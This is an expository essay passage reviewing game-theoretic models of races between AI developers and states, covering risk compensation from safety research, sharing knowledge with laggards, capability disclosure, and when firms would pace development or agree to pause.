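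Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains this with a curve showing the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. After the breakthrough, a system with the same performance is safer than before. But a company can also choose higher performance at the old level of safety, and one that fears losing to a rival will use some or all of the improvement that way. Companies already at what the group calls the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, cannot do this, so for them a safety improvement always reduces risk.

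In this model, competition usually erodes the benefit of safety research without raising total risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that total risk can rise, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. It describes this as highly unlikely in practice.

In the working draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that risk can rise more readily. They model two states racing to deploy a technology that gives the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every round, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, up to the most powerful one its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win. The risk of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it deploys, so the risk is high for the most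 powerful version it can build and low for a version one step below. A state that waits may move up a level before the next round, and at level 3 it can deploy with no risk.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures hostility, meaning how much a state minds its rival's victory. At e = 0.3, losing the race is three-tenths as bad as a disaster.

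Stafford and colleagues consider a case where e = 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. They vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version available and report the safest equilibrium for each value.

| Risk of the most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard reaches level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys it | Deploys it | Deploy it |
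| About 17% to 20% | Deploys a weaker version | Waits | Deploy it |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy a weaker version |

If a safety discovery cut this risk from 21 to 16 percent, both states would go from waiting to deploying everything they have. The most powerful version would be safer, but the race would be more likely to end in disaster overall because the states would now use that version. Further discoveries would then reduce the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying everything and could not respond by deploying more.

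Safety discoveries are more likely to help when rivals are more hostile, although more hostility never makes this race safer. Bitter enemies will deploy dangerous versions anyway, whereas a small safety improvement may lead milder rivals to deploy when they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to cut the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead of the dangerous one.

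The two models differ partly in the choices they allow. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, a state has at most three ways to deploy, so a small improvement can lead it to switch to a much riskier one. Companies also face some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they can adjust many other things gradually. The real effect probably varies by decision.

### Evidence from cars, aircraft and AI

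The risk rises in the worked example because each extra bit of speed is worth the same. If each extra bit is instead worth less than the one before, with a total gain of x − x²/2, the developer chooses x = σ/(σ + 4). When σ goes from 4 to 8, the developer speeds up from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the disaster probability falls from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. It would have fallen to 1.6 percent without the extra speed. The extra speed offsets only part of the reduction in risk here, because the developer has less to gain by going faster. But when σ goes from 1 to 2, the risk rises from 2.0 to 2.8 percent.

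*Notes on risk compensation* reaches a similar result for a single AI lab. The lab chooses a level of capabilities C and survives with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. Its payoff is C + k if it survives and 0 if it does not, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k when S is at least k, so more safety work leads it to build more capabilities. With k = 1, its chance of survival falls from 100 percent at S = 1, where it builds nothing, to 61 percent at S = 2 and 47 percent at S = 4. If life without AI were exactly as bad as the catastrophe (k = 0), the chance of survival would be 37 percent for any amount of safety work.

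The essay doesn't present these figures as forecasts. They are based on the assumption that the lab can always gain more by building more. In the essay's account, the curve would be U-shaped if that gain had a limit, as with flying. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements reduced the accident rate per flight, and airlines had little reason to fly more recklessly in response, since this would save passengers only a little time and money.

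Studies of other industries have found mixed results. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in American NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning. Many other studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The essay points out that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, so a study can end too early to detect the effect. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. The essay's guess is that compensation is usually partial.

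The racing results are probably more relevant to AI than the results for ordinary driving, because AI developers also gain from being slightly ahead. But a racing driver suffers much of the harm from a crash, while most of the harm from a disaster caused by an AI company can fall on people outside it.

The evidence from AI itself is very thin. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but the essay does not measure the effect. One commenter replied that AI labs were not meaningfully holding back for safety, so safety work could not make them less cautious and was simply good. The author agreed that labs showed little restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing.

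Anthropic limited the early release of Claude Mythos Preview partly because of what attackers might do with similar tools. Better safeguards against misuse could let a developer make such a model generally available sooner. That could still be a good outcome, but it means developers cannot assume they will keep the full benefit of a safety technique they share.

The risk also depends on what a developer shares. A rival that receives a new safeguard knows its model is safer than before, which encourages it to go faster. If it instead receives a report of a fault, it learns that the model is more dangerous than it thought, which should make it more careful, at least until it fixes the fault. The same commenter argued that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are, so that the most optimistic one is less likely to press ahead alone. By this reasoning, OpenAI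 and Anthropic gave each other a fairly safe kind of help when they reported faults to each other in 2025.

### Helping a laggard catch up

Developers can also change the risk by changing who is ahead. In the race that Stafford and colleagues describe, a laggard at level 1 can compete immediately only by deploying its best version, which it barely understands. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful at much lower risk. Helping it catch up can therefore make it more careful, but only if it would otherwise have deployed the riskier version.

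Whether the laggard would gamble depends on e·w, where e is hostility and w is the chance that deploying its weak version ends the race, by a win or by a disaster. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other risks and the pace of progress, there are three cases. If e·w is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk whether or not they are level. For example, if the cautious risk is 1 percent, a laggard with e = 0.3 and w = 0.05 would wait, since its e·w is 0.015, below the threshold of 0.02. If e·w is somewhat higher, the laggard waits while it is behind, but both states deploy cautious versions once they are level, so helping it catch up raises the risk. If e·w is higher still, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and helping it catch up lowers the risk.

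A laggard that gambles on safety can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects the laggard to cause a disaster, it may deploy early to end the race before that happens.

The size of the laggard's gap affects the risk through w. A laggard that is very far behind has little chance of winning by cutting corners, so it doesn't try. If the leader gives it enough help to have a real chance of winning but not enough to catch up, it may start cutting corners. Partial help can therefore be worse than either no help or a lot of help. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this too generally, and think reducing hostility may work better than trying to adjust the gap.

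For two companies that could both survive the other's victory, e is probably low. Helping the laggard catch up would then either leave the risk unchanged or increase it. For governments that see a rival's lead as a threat to their existence, the same help might prevent a gamble.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a similar problem with cheap computing power. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Giving one developer a discount can make everyone less safe if the discount is too small. A large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favored developer is free to be careful. This second result depends on better performance having no value beyond winning the race.

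Giving the discount to the developer that fears a disaster more can also raise the total risk. The less careful developer may cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. Jensen and colleagues find that a developer which is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors is often the wrong one to subsidise. They tested these claims by computer on many combinations of parameters but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

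### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might avoid these problems by giving knowledge only to a laggard that agrees not to race. The laggard would offer restraint in return, instead of the know-how that von Hippel's engineers exchanged. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working draft, names the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

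In the model, two states choose in each round whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some everyday value, and at an unknown point one of them will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing for good, as under grim trigger.

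The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

Both sides accept the deal only at certain gaps. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, because it will probably win anyway. Both accept only at a gap of two. High stakes can make a deal possible, because a leader with more to lose will give up more to avoid a race. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap. If the everyday value of each discovery is very high, there is no gap at which both sides accept.

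They also explain why paying the laggard in cash may fail. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind in every round, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before then. The leader foresees that and stops paying earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the first payment, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing and the leader always has a reason to keep its promise.

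Inspections help but are not always necessary. The bargain can survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, for example when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. It can also survive if the leader can hide its discoveries, provided it hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. But the bargain can then end if the leader is unlucky and makes no discoveries for a while, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has found nothing or is cheating.

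The model has a serious gap in how it treats risk compensation. Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard runs no risk of an accident when it uses knowledge the leader has already tested. In the worked example above, the receiver of safety knowledge moved faster and had more accidents. Stafford and Trager's assumption and the bargain's promise not to do research each rule out that outcome. If the laggard could use shared knowledge in dangerous ways that the agreement does not cover, the risk could rise even if neither side cheated.

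The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the idea only in part. Stafford and Trager describe how countries without nuclear weapons demanded access to civilian nuclear technology during the negotiations and got it written into the treaty. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But Stafford and Trager also cite studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek and acquire weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. AI developers would face the same difficulty, and perhaps a worse one, because the methods for training useful and dangerous models overlap so much.

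### Telling a rival how capable one is

A developer can also help a rival by revealing how capable its own systems are, so that the rival can plan instead of guessing. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study when this makes a race safer. In their model, two states each have a given capability and choose their level of safety, and each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its level of safety.

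Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure this as m. A state whose performance is ahead by 0.5 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5m)). This probability is 62 percent at m = 1 and more than 99 percent at m = 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

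If two states learn each other's capability and find that they are far apart, the laggard has less reason to cut corners and the leader can be more careful. But if they find that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the limit of a perfectly decisive race, the leader's level of safety equals its capability lead divided by the hostility between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, the leader has a 50 percent chance of deploying safely if its lead is 0.45, and no chance if it has no lead.

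In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier found disclosure dangerous between hostile rivals, but in their model the better performer always won. The race is at least as safe when the states do not know even their own capability as it is in the other cases, though no developer could arrange that.

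Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. Reliable information might have prevented much of that build-up. When the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, gave the United States reliable information that its rival was closer to success than it had thought, it sped up its own programme. These cases fit the theory, but the authors chose them to illustrate it, and many other things drove both races.

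It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. An early draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if it depends on finding new algorithms. Developers do both. The more they rely on computing power, the more dangerous it is for close rivals to learn their exact positions in the race.

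The journal version adds that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety also counts, because each side then benefits less from its own care. This probably applies to AI, where companies that are behind also deploy powerful models.

If the race is decisive, leaving unreleased models out of the agreement OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 would have helped safety in one way, because neither company would have learned how close the other's next model was.

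## Slowing down together when a disaster would hit everyone

In the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, the laggard holds back because the leader shares knowledge in return. Developers might also hold back without such a bargain if each thinks that racing could cause a disaster that hits them all. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

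Those are the preferences of players in a stag hunt. Remarks at a conference are weak evidence of what a company would do, but several recent models show when a purely self-interested developer would have these preferences.

### A single choice between building and pausing

In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each of two sides either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to get there first, and if both build, each has an even chance. With probability 1 − q the winner controls what it has built, gains W, and costs the loser W. With probability q it loses control, and both sides lose D. (Here q is the probability of disaster. In the earlier discussion of the stag hunt it was the probability that the other side cooperates.)

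The last two columns use W = 1 and D = 9.

| Outcome for one side | Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone (t) | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neither builds (r) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (p) | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| The other builds alone (s) | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

Both sides always prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A side that expects the other to build should always build too, because by pausing it would face the same risk of disaster and be sure to lose. Only the order of t and r can change. Building alone beats a joint pause when (1 − q)W > qD, which rearranges to

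q < W/(W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. The crossover reaches 50 percent only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash also stressed how terrible losing would be, but as the essay points out, the crossover doesn't depend on that, because a developer doesn't lose the race if both pause or if it builds alone.

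The fear of losing still matters because it raises the trust that a pause requires. With these payoffs, a side should pause if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is above (1 − q)W/(qD). For D = 9W, that threshold is 44 percent when q is 20 percent and 90 percent when q is 11 percent. Just above the crossover, then, a pause is possible only if each side is nearly certain that the other will pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44 percent threshold would rise to 62 percent. The essay accepts that assurance and verification are the hard part.

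The two sides must also roughly agree about the danger. Suppose A puts q at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. B will build regardless of what A does, and if A knows this, A will build too, so the lower estimate determines what both sides do.

Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more, which the essay takes as evidence that cooperation is possible by their own estimates. Whether it is possible also depends on W, the value they place on winning. One reader replied that W could be very large for an individual decision-maker, because superintelligence could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to think W is smaller than governments assume. A country may need a long lead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal the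 model or sabotage the data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also show that racing can be dangerous and still be each side's best choice. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with t = 4, r = 3, p = 2 and s = 0, and lower p to 1 to account for the risks of racing. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so each side still does best by racing. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. By the formula for repeated games, the lower p makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the discount factor it requires falls from one half to one third. However, they intend the numbers only as a ranking.

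### Models in which the dilemma survives

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, have two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) in either case, and the country that gets there first earns more than the other. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

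(0.5 − x) × (payoff from being first − payoff from being second) > c,

and otherwise a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 8 more than being second and a lone accelerator wins three times in four, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the dilemma disappears once c exceeds 2.

This result is nearly the same as the essay's, despite the titles. In both models, a large enough shared danger turns the dilemma into a problem of trust. They differ on how large the danger is relative to the prize, which neither measures.

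Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of the game in which AGI may arrive in any round. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, both countries can be kept slow by each one's threat to speed up permanently if the other does. This requires that they earn more from ordinary AI in the meantime when both are slow than when both are fast. Companies may not meet that condition, since faster development usually gives them better products to sell.

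*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a working paper from Vanderbilt University, presents a more pessimistic model. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, on a continuous scale. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest developer passes a limit that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, a developer with looseness x wins with probability proportional to xᵏ, where a higher k makes a small advantage more decisive.

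A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk of disaster, because that risk depends only on the least careful developer. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally careful, and the one that most values winning determines how careful they can be. Taking the least possible care is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria may also exist, but only if no developer would gain by taking less care.

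Suppose there are two developers, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and risk rises linearly with looseness. Polborn's formula then gives a probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 6.7 percent at k = 3 and 42 percent at k = 30, provided the technology can be that dangerous. In the essay's model, developers with nearly the same values could agree to pause at any risk above about 10 percent.

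The difference comes from how far a side must go when it cheats. In the essay, a side that breaks a pause takes on the whole risk q at once. In Polborn's model, it can loosen its restraints slightly, which adds little risk but may bring a large advantage. At k = 30, being 1 percent looser than the rival raises the chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent. The rival has the same temptation, and neither side reaches a point where the next small step looks much worse than the last.

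Polborn's assumption fits ordinary competition better, because companies adjust their testing, safeguards and release dates by degrees. The essay's assumption is a better fit for a pause with a clear limit, such as a ban on training above a certain size, provided that developers can see when someone exceeds it.

Polborn uses the Manhattan Project to show how hard it is to settle on a probability. Some of its physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls this precision pure fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Bomb designers later left the contribution of one lithium isotope out of their calculations, and the explosion was two and a half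 times as large as they had predicted.

### When one side is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) again gives each country two choices, but lets one start ahead. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1.

If the countries start level, the winner takes everything, and capability fairly reliably predicts who wins, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

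A lead can create a situation that Roussel and colleagues call subversion, which doesn't arise between equals. When the leader is moderately far ahead and C = 2, it does best to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and most of the danger comes from its own haste. The laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from about 12 to 38 percent.

They conclude that a moratorium could be in a country's own interest, and cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. However, a country that "pauses" in their model can still win the race, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. Each country in the model also chooses only once, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

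### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each change speed at any time and see the other's changes. They wrote the paper after Amodei and other executives called in September 2026 for developers to pace frontier AI development. It is the most complete account so far of when firms might do so out of self-interest.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability the world can currently handle without risk. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed gains capability faster than the threshold rises. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh call the disaster's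 arrival rate the hazard.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′). The firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profit at a rate ρ that is larger than α − β.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant h. If both pace, meaning that they move at speed g and stay on the threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no risk. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. For each unit of current profit, the two paths are worth

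pacing: 1/(ρ − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(ρ + h − (α − β)).

Racing is worth more if h is below the model's first cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β). The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1, ρ = 3 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard h | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing and pacing |
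| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

Below the first cutoff, no threat can make the firms pace forever. A firm that races from a level start is always at least as capable as its rival, so it alone determines the hazard, and the most the rival can do to reduce its profits is keep up. Racing therefore guarantees the firm at least the joint racing payoff, here 0.43, which is more than the 0.40 it would get from pacing. Both firms are better off racing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and only outsiders could want them to slow down.

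Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together, but neither can make that happen alone. If one firm slows down while an equally advanced rival keeps racing, the rival still pushes the frontier past the threshold. At h = 0.7, a firm that paces forever beside a racing rival gets only 0.27. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

The second cutoff comes from the choice of a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold, with a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a short time τ, it avoids a probability hτ of losing everything, but it ends up less capable by (1 − g)τ, which lowers its later profits by a fraction α(1 − g)τ. The leader does better by slowing down if h > (1 − g)α. The rival's effect on profits, β, is not in this condition because the rival races whether or not the leader slows down.

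Above this cutoff, "always race" is no longer a best reply in every situation, the standard Fudenberg and Koh use. But the argument depends on one firm being ahead, because a firm that slows down from a level start cannot hold the frontier back. A high hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that level firms will begin to pace.

The hazard may instead rise as the firms get further above the threshold. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The cutoffs stay the same.

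In the middle region, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a firm can slow down out of self-interest. It needs only to believe that its rival will slow down for as long as the firm does, and will race if the firm doesn't.

### How quickly a rival must notice

The results so far assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If each firm instead had to choose between racing and pacing once and for all, without seeing the other's choice, the game at h = 0.7 would be a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that raced beside a pacing rival would get t = 0.45, and the other payoffs would be r = 0.40, p = 0.37 and s = 0.27. Firms can keep pacing in the full model only because each can see the other cheat and respond.

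Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, L. A firm deploys each new capability a fixed time after developing it, and the capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that cheats can race for L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but stays behind by (1 − g)L.

With the same numbers, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(−2.2L)/2.7.

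The discount rate and the hazard add up to 3.7. While the rival still paces, profit growth is α − βg = 1.5, and subtracting it gives 2.2. Once the rival races, profit growth falls to α − β = 1, which gives 2.7. With a lag of L, the payoff from cheating is about 0.455 − 0.084e^(−2.2L). This is 0.37 with no lag and approaches 0.45 as the lag grows. It equals the pacing payoff of 0.40 when e^(−2.2L) is about 0.65, or L ≈ 0.2.

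Pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is no longer than about 0.2 of the model's time units, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. After a lag of that length, a firm that cheats leads by about 0.1 units of capability. This lead raises its profits by about 10 percent compared with a level race, which is just enough to make up for the danger.

| Hazard h | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
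|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

When the hazard is 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by racing while its rival paces, even if the rival never notices. Joint pacing therefore remains an equilibrium however long the detection lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, at any lag and any hazard, because a firm that slows down alone cannot stop its rival from creating the risk.

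Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator with access to their work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can make close rivals more dangerous, but the states in their model choose their level of safety only once and cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. When developers can respond to each other, disclosure also makes cheating less profitable. Leaving unreleased models out of a testing agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, would give up that benefit.

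The lag model leaves out any risk from undeployed models, so in that respect it probably understates the problem. If a company can cause a disaster with a model it uses only internally, the danger begins before its rival can see the model.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a different kind of danger, which comes only from further development. A firm that stops developing can never restart, but once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep selling what they have. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but later than they would like. With the same form of profits as before, they would do best jointly by stopping when the hazard reaches α − β. Competition may keep them going until it reaches α, because each firm ignores the profit its own progress takes from the other.

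If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster is certain. A firm that stops first lets its rival pull ahead, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too.

Faster detection can help or hurt when the firms also doubt each other's rationality. Suppose each thinks the other may be a type that never stops. If they plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Quick detection strengthens this temptation, because a short wait does the firm little harm. If instead one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow, quick detection helps, because a rational rival follows sooner.

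In one of their examples, the odds that the rival is rational are only 9 to 100. The firms can still agree to stop together if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 time units. If the lag is between about 0.6 and 2.3, the temptation to wait destroys the agreement, and rational firms race to disaster. Below 0.6, it becomes worthwhile to be the first to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, though only at certain levels of trust. In this example, the dangerous range disappears once the odds reach about 13 to 100.

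### Safety progress, patience and waiting for a laggard

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because a pacing firm gives up less speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 1/2 to 3/4 halves the hazard cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.7 is above both, so firms can sustain pacing at any lag. When the hazard depends on distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the increase in pacing's appeal is at least as strong as this second effect, provided the hazard's rate of increase does not grow as the firms get further above the threshold.

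Safety work can also increase risk if it makes capabilities above the threshold less deadly without moving the threshold. Suppose it cuts the hazard from 0.7 to 0.4. Firms that were pacing at no risk would now rather race, and would face a hazard of 0.4. This is another case of risk compensation, and a developer could cause it by sharing safety knowledge. In this model, it is better to share knowledge that raises the level of capability a rival can safely reach than knowledge that makes overshooting that level more survivable.

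Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows as the firms race further ahead of safety, because the greatest risks come late and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change either cutoff, but it does make a longer lag tolerable, because the cheat's early profits count for less against what follows. With h = 0.7, lowering ρ from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to about 0.32.

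Under the pacing strategy, when one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up and the leader may slow down to wait for it. The leader loses part of its advantage by waiting, but both firms will pace once they are level. If the leader raced instead, the laggard would race behind it and the danger would never end. The laggard has a reason to hurry, since waiting is less attractive to the leader when the gap is wide.

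With the numbers used above and h = 0.7, a leader on the threshold should wait if the laggard is less than about 0.1 behind. At a gap of 0.05, for example, waiting is worth 0.38 and racing 0.37. If the gap is wider than about 0.1, the leader does better by racing forever, even though a disaster will eventually end its profits. This result differs from the subversion that Roussel and colleagues describe, in which a careful leader gives the laggard a reason to gamble. In their model the laggard has only one chance to overtake, but here it knows that if it overtakes and keeps going, the leader will race again.

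Firms that have already gone well beyond the threshold may also refuse to pause, because they would face the hazard until safety caught up and earn no growth in return. With the same numbers, two equally advanced firms do better by pausing than by racing on only if they are less than about 0.035 above the threshold, a gap that safety progress would close in 0.07 time units. Self-interested firms would therefore support an agreement to stay within safe limits much more readily than an agreement to return to them.

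### More firms, unpaid safety work and other people's losses

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. If a third firm always races, it sets the hazard for everyone, so the other two gain little by pacing. The effect of adding more self-interested firms is less clear. In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two developers, as long as nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls from 6.7 percent with two developers to 2.6 percent with ten, because a small advantage over one rival is less likely to decide a contest with many.

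Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the opposite when firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Their model seems closer to current AI development, where companies must allocate limited computing power and staff, but neither result settles how many developers would be safest.

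Safety progress is also free in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, and both always know where it is. In practice, someone has to pay for the research. Both firms benefit when the threshold rises, so each would like the other to do the work. If they leave it to each other, g falls, both cutoffs rise and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Real developers also disagree about how much capability is safe. A firm that puts the threshold higher than its rival does may believe it is pacing, while the rival thinks it is racing and punishes it.

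In this model, the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the losses of others, so their cutoffs are conservative estimates of when restraint is possible, but they don't show when it is desirable. At h = 0.3, racing gives the two firms together about 0.07 more than pacing. If outsiders also lose E in a disaster, racing adds about 0.09E to their expected loss, discounted at the same rate. Leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress, racing does net harm once E exceeds about 0.77, slightly less than the two firms are worth together. Other people would probably lose far more than that in a disaster that ended the whole industry, yet at this hazard both firms would choose to race.

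Firms that cooperate don't necessarily choose the safest option. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms are patient enough that ρ + h is below α, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it expects its own. People outside the firms would share the danger during both firms' turns without having a say in the decision.

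## Making an agreement between developers hold

Two developers that would both prefer to go slower still have to agree on a quantity to limit, a way for each to check whether the other keeps to the limit, a response if it doesn't, and terms that the developer in the lead will accept. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies published proposals that meet some of these needs much better than others.

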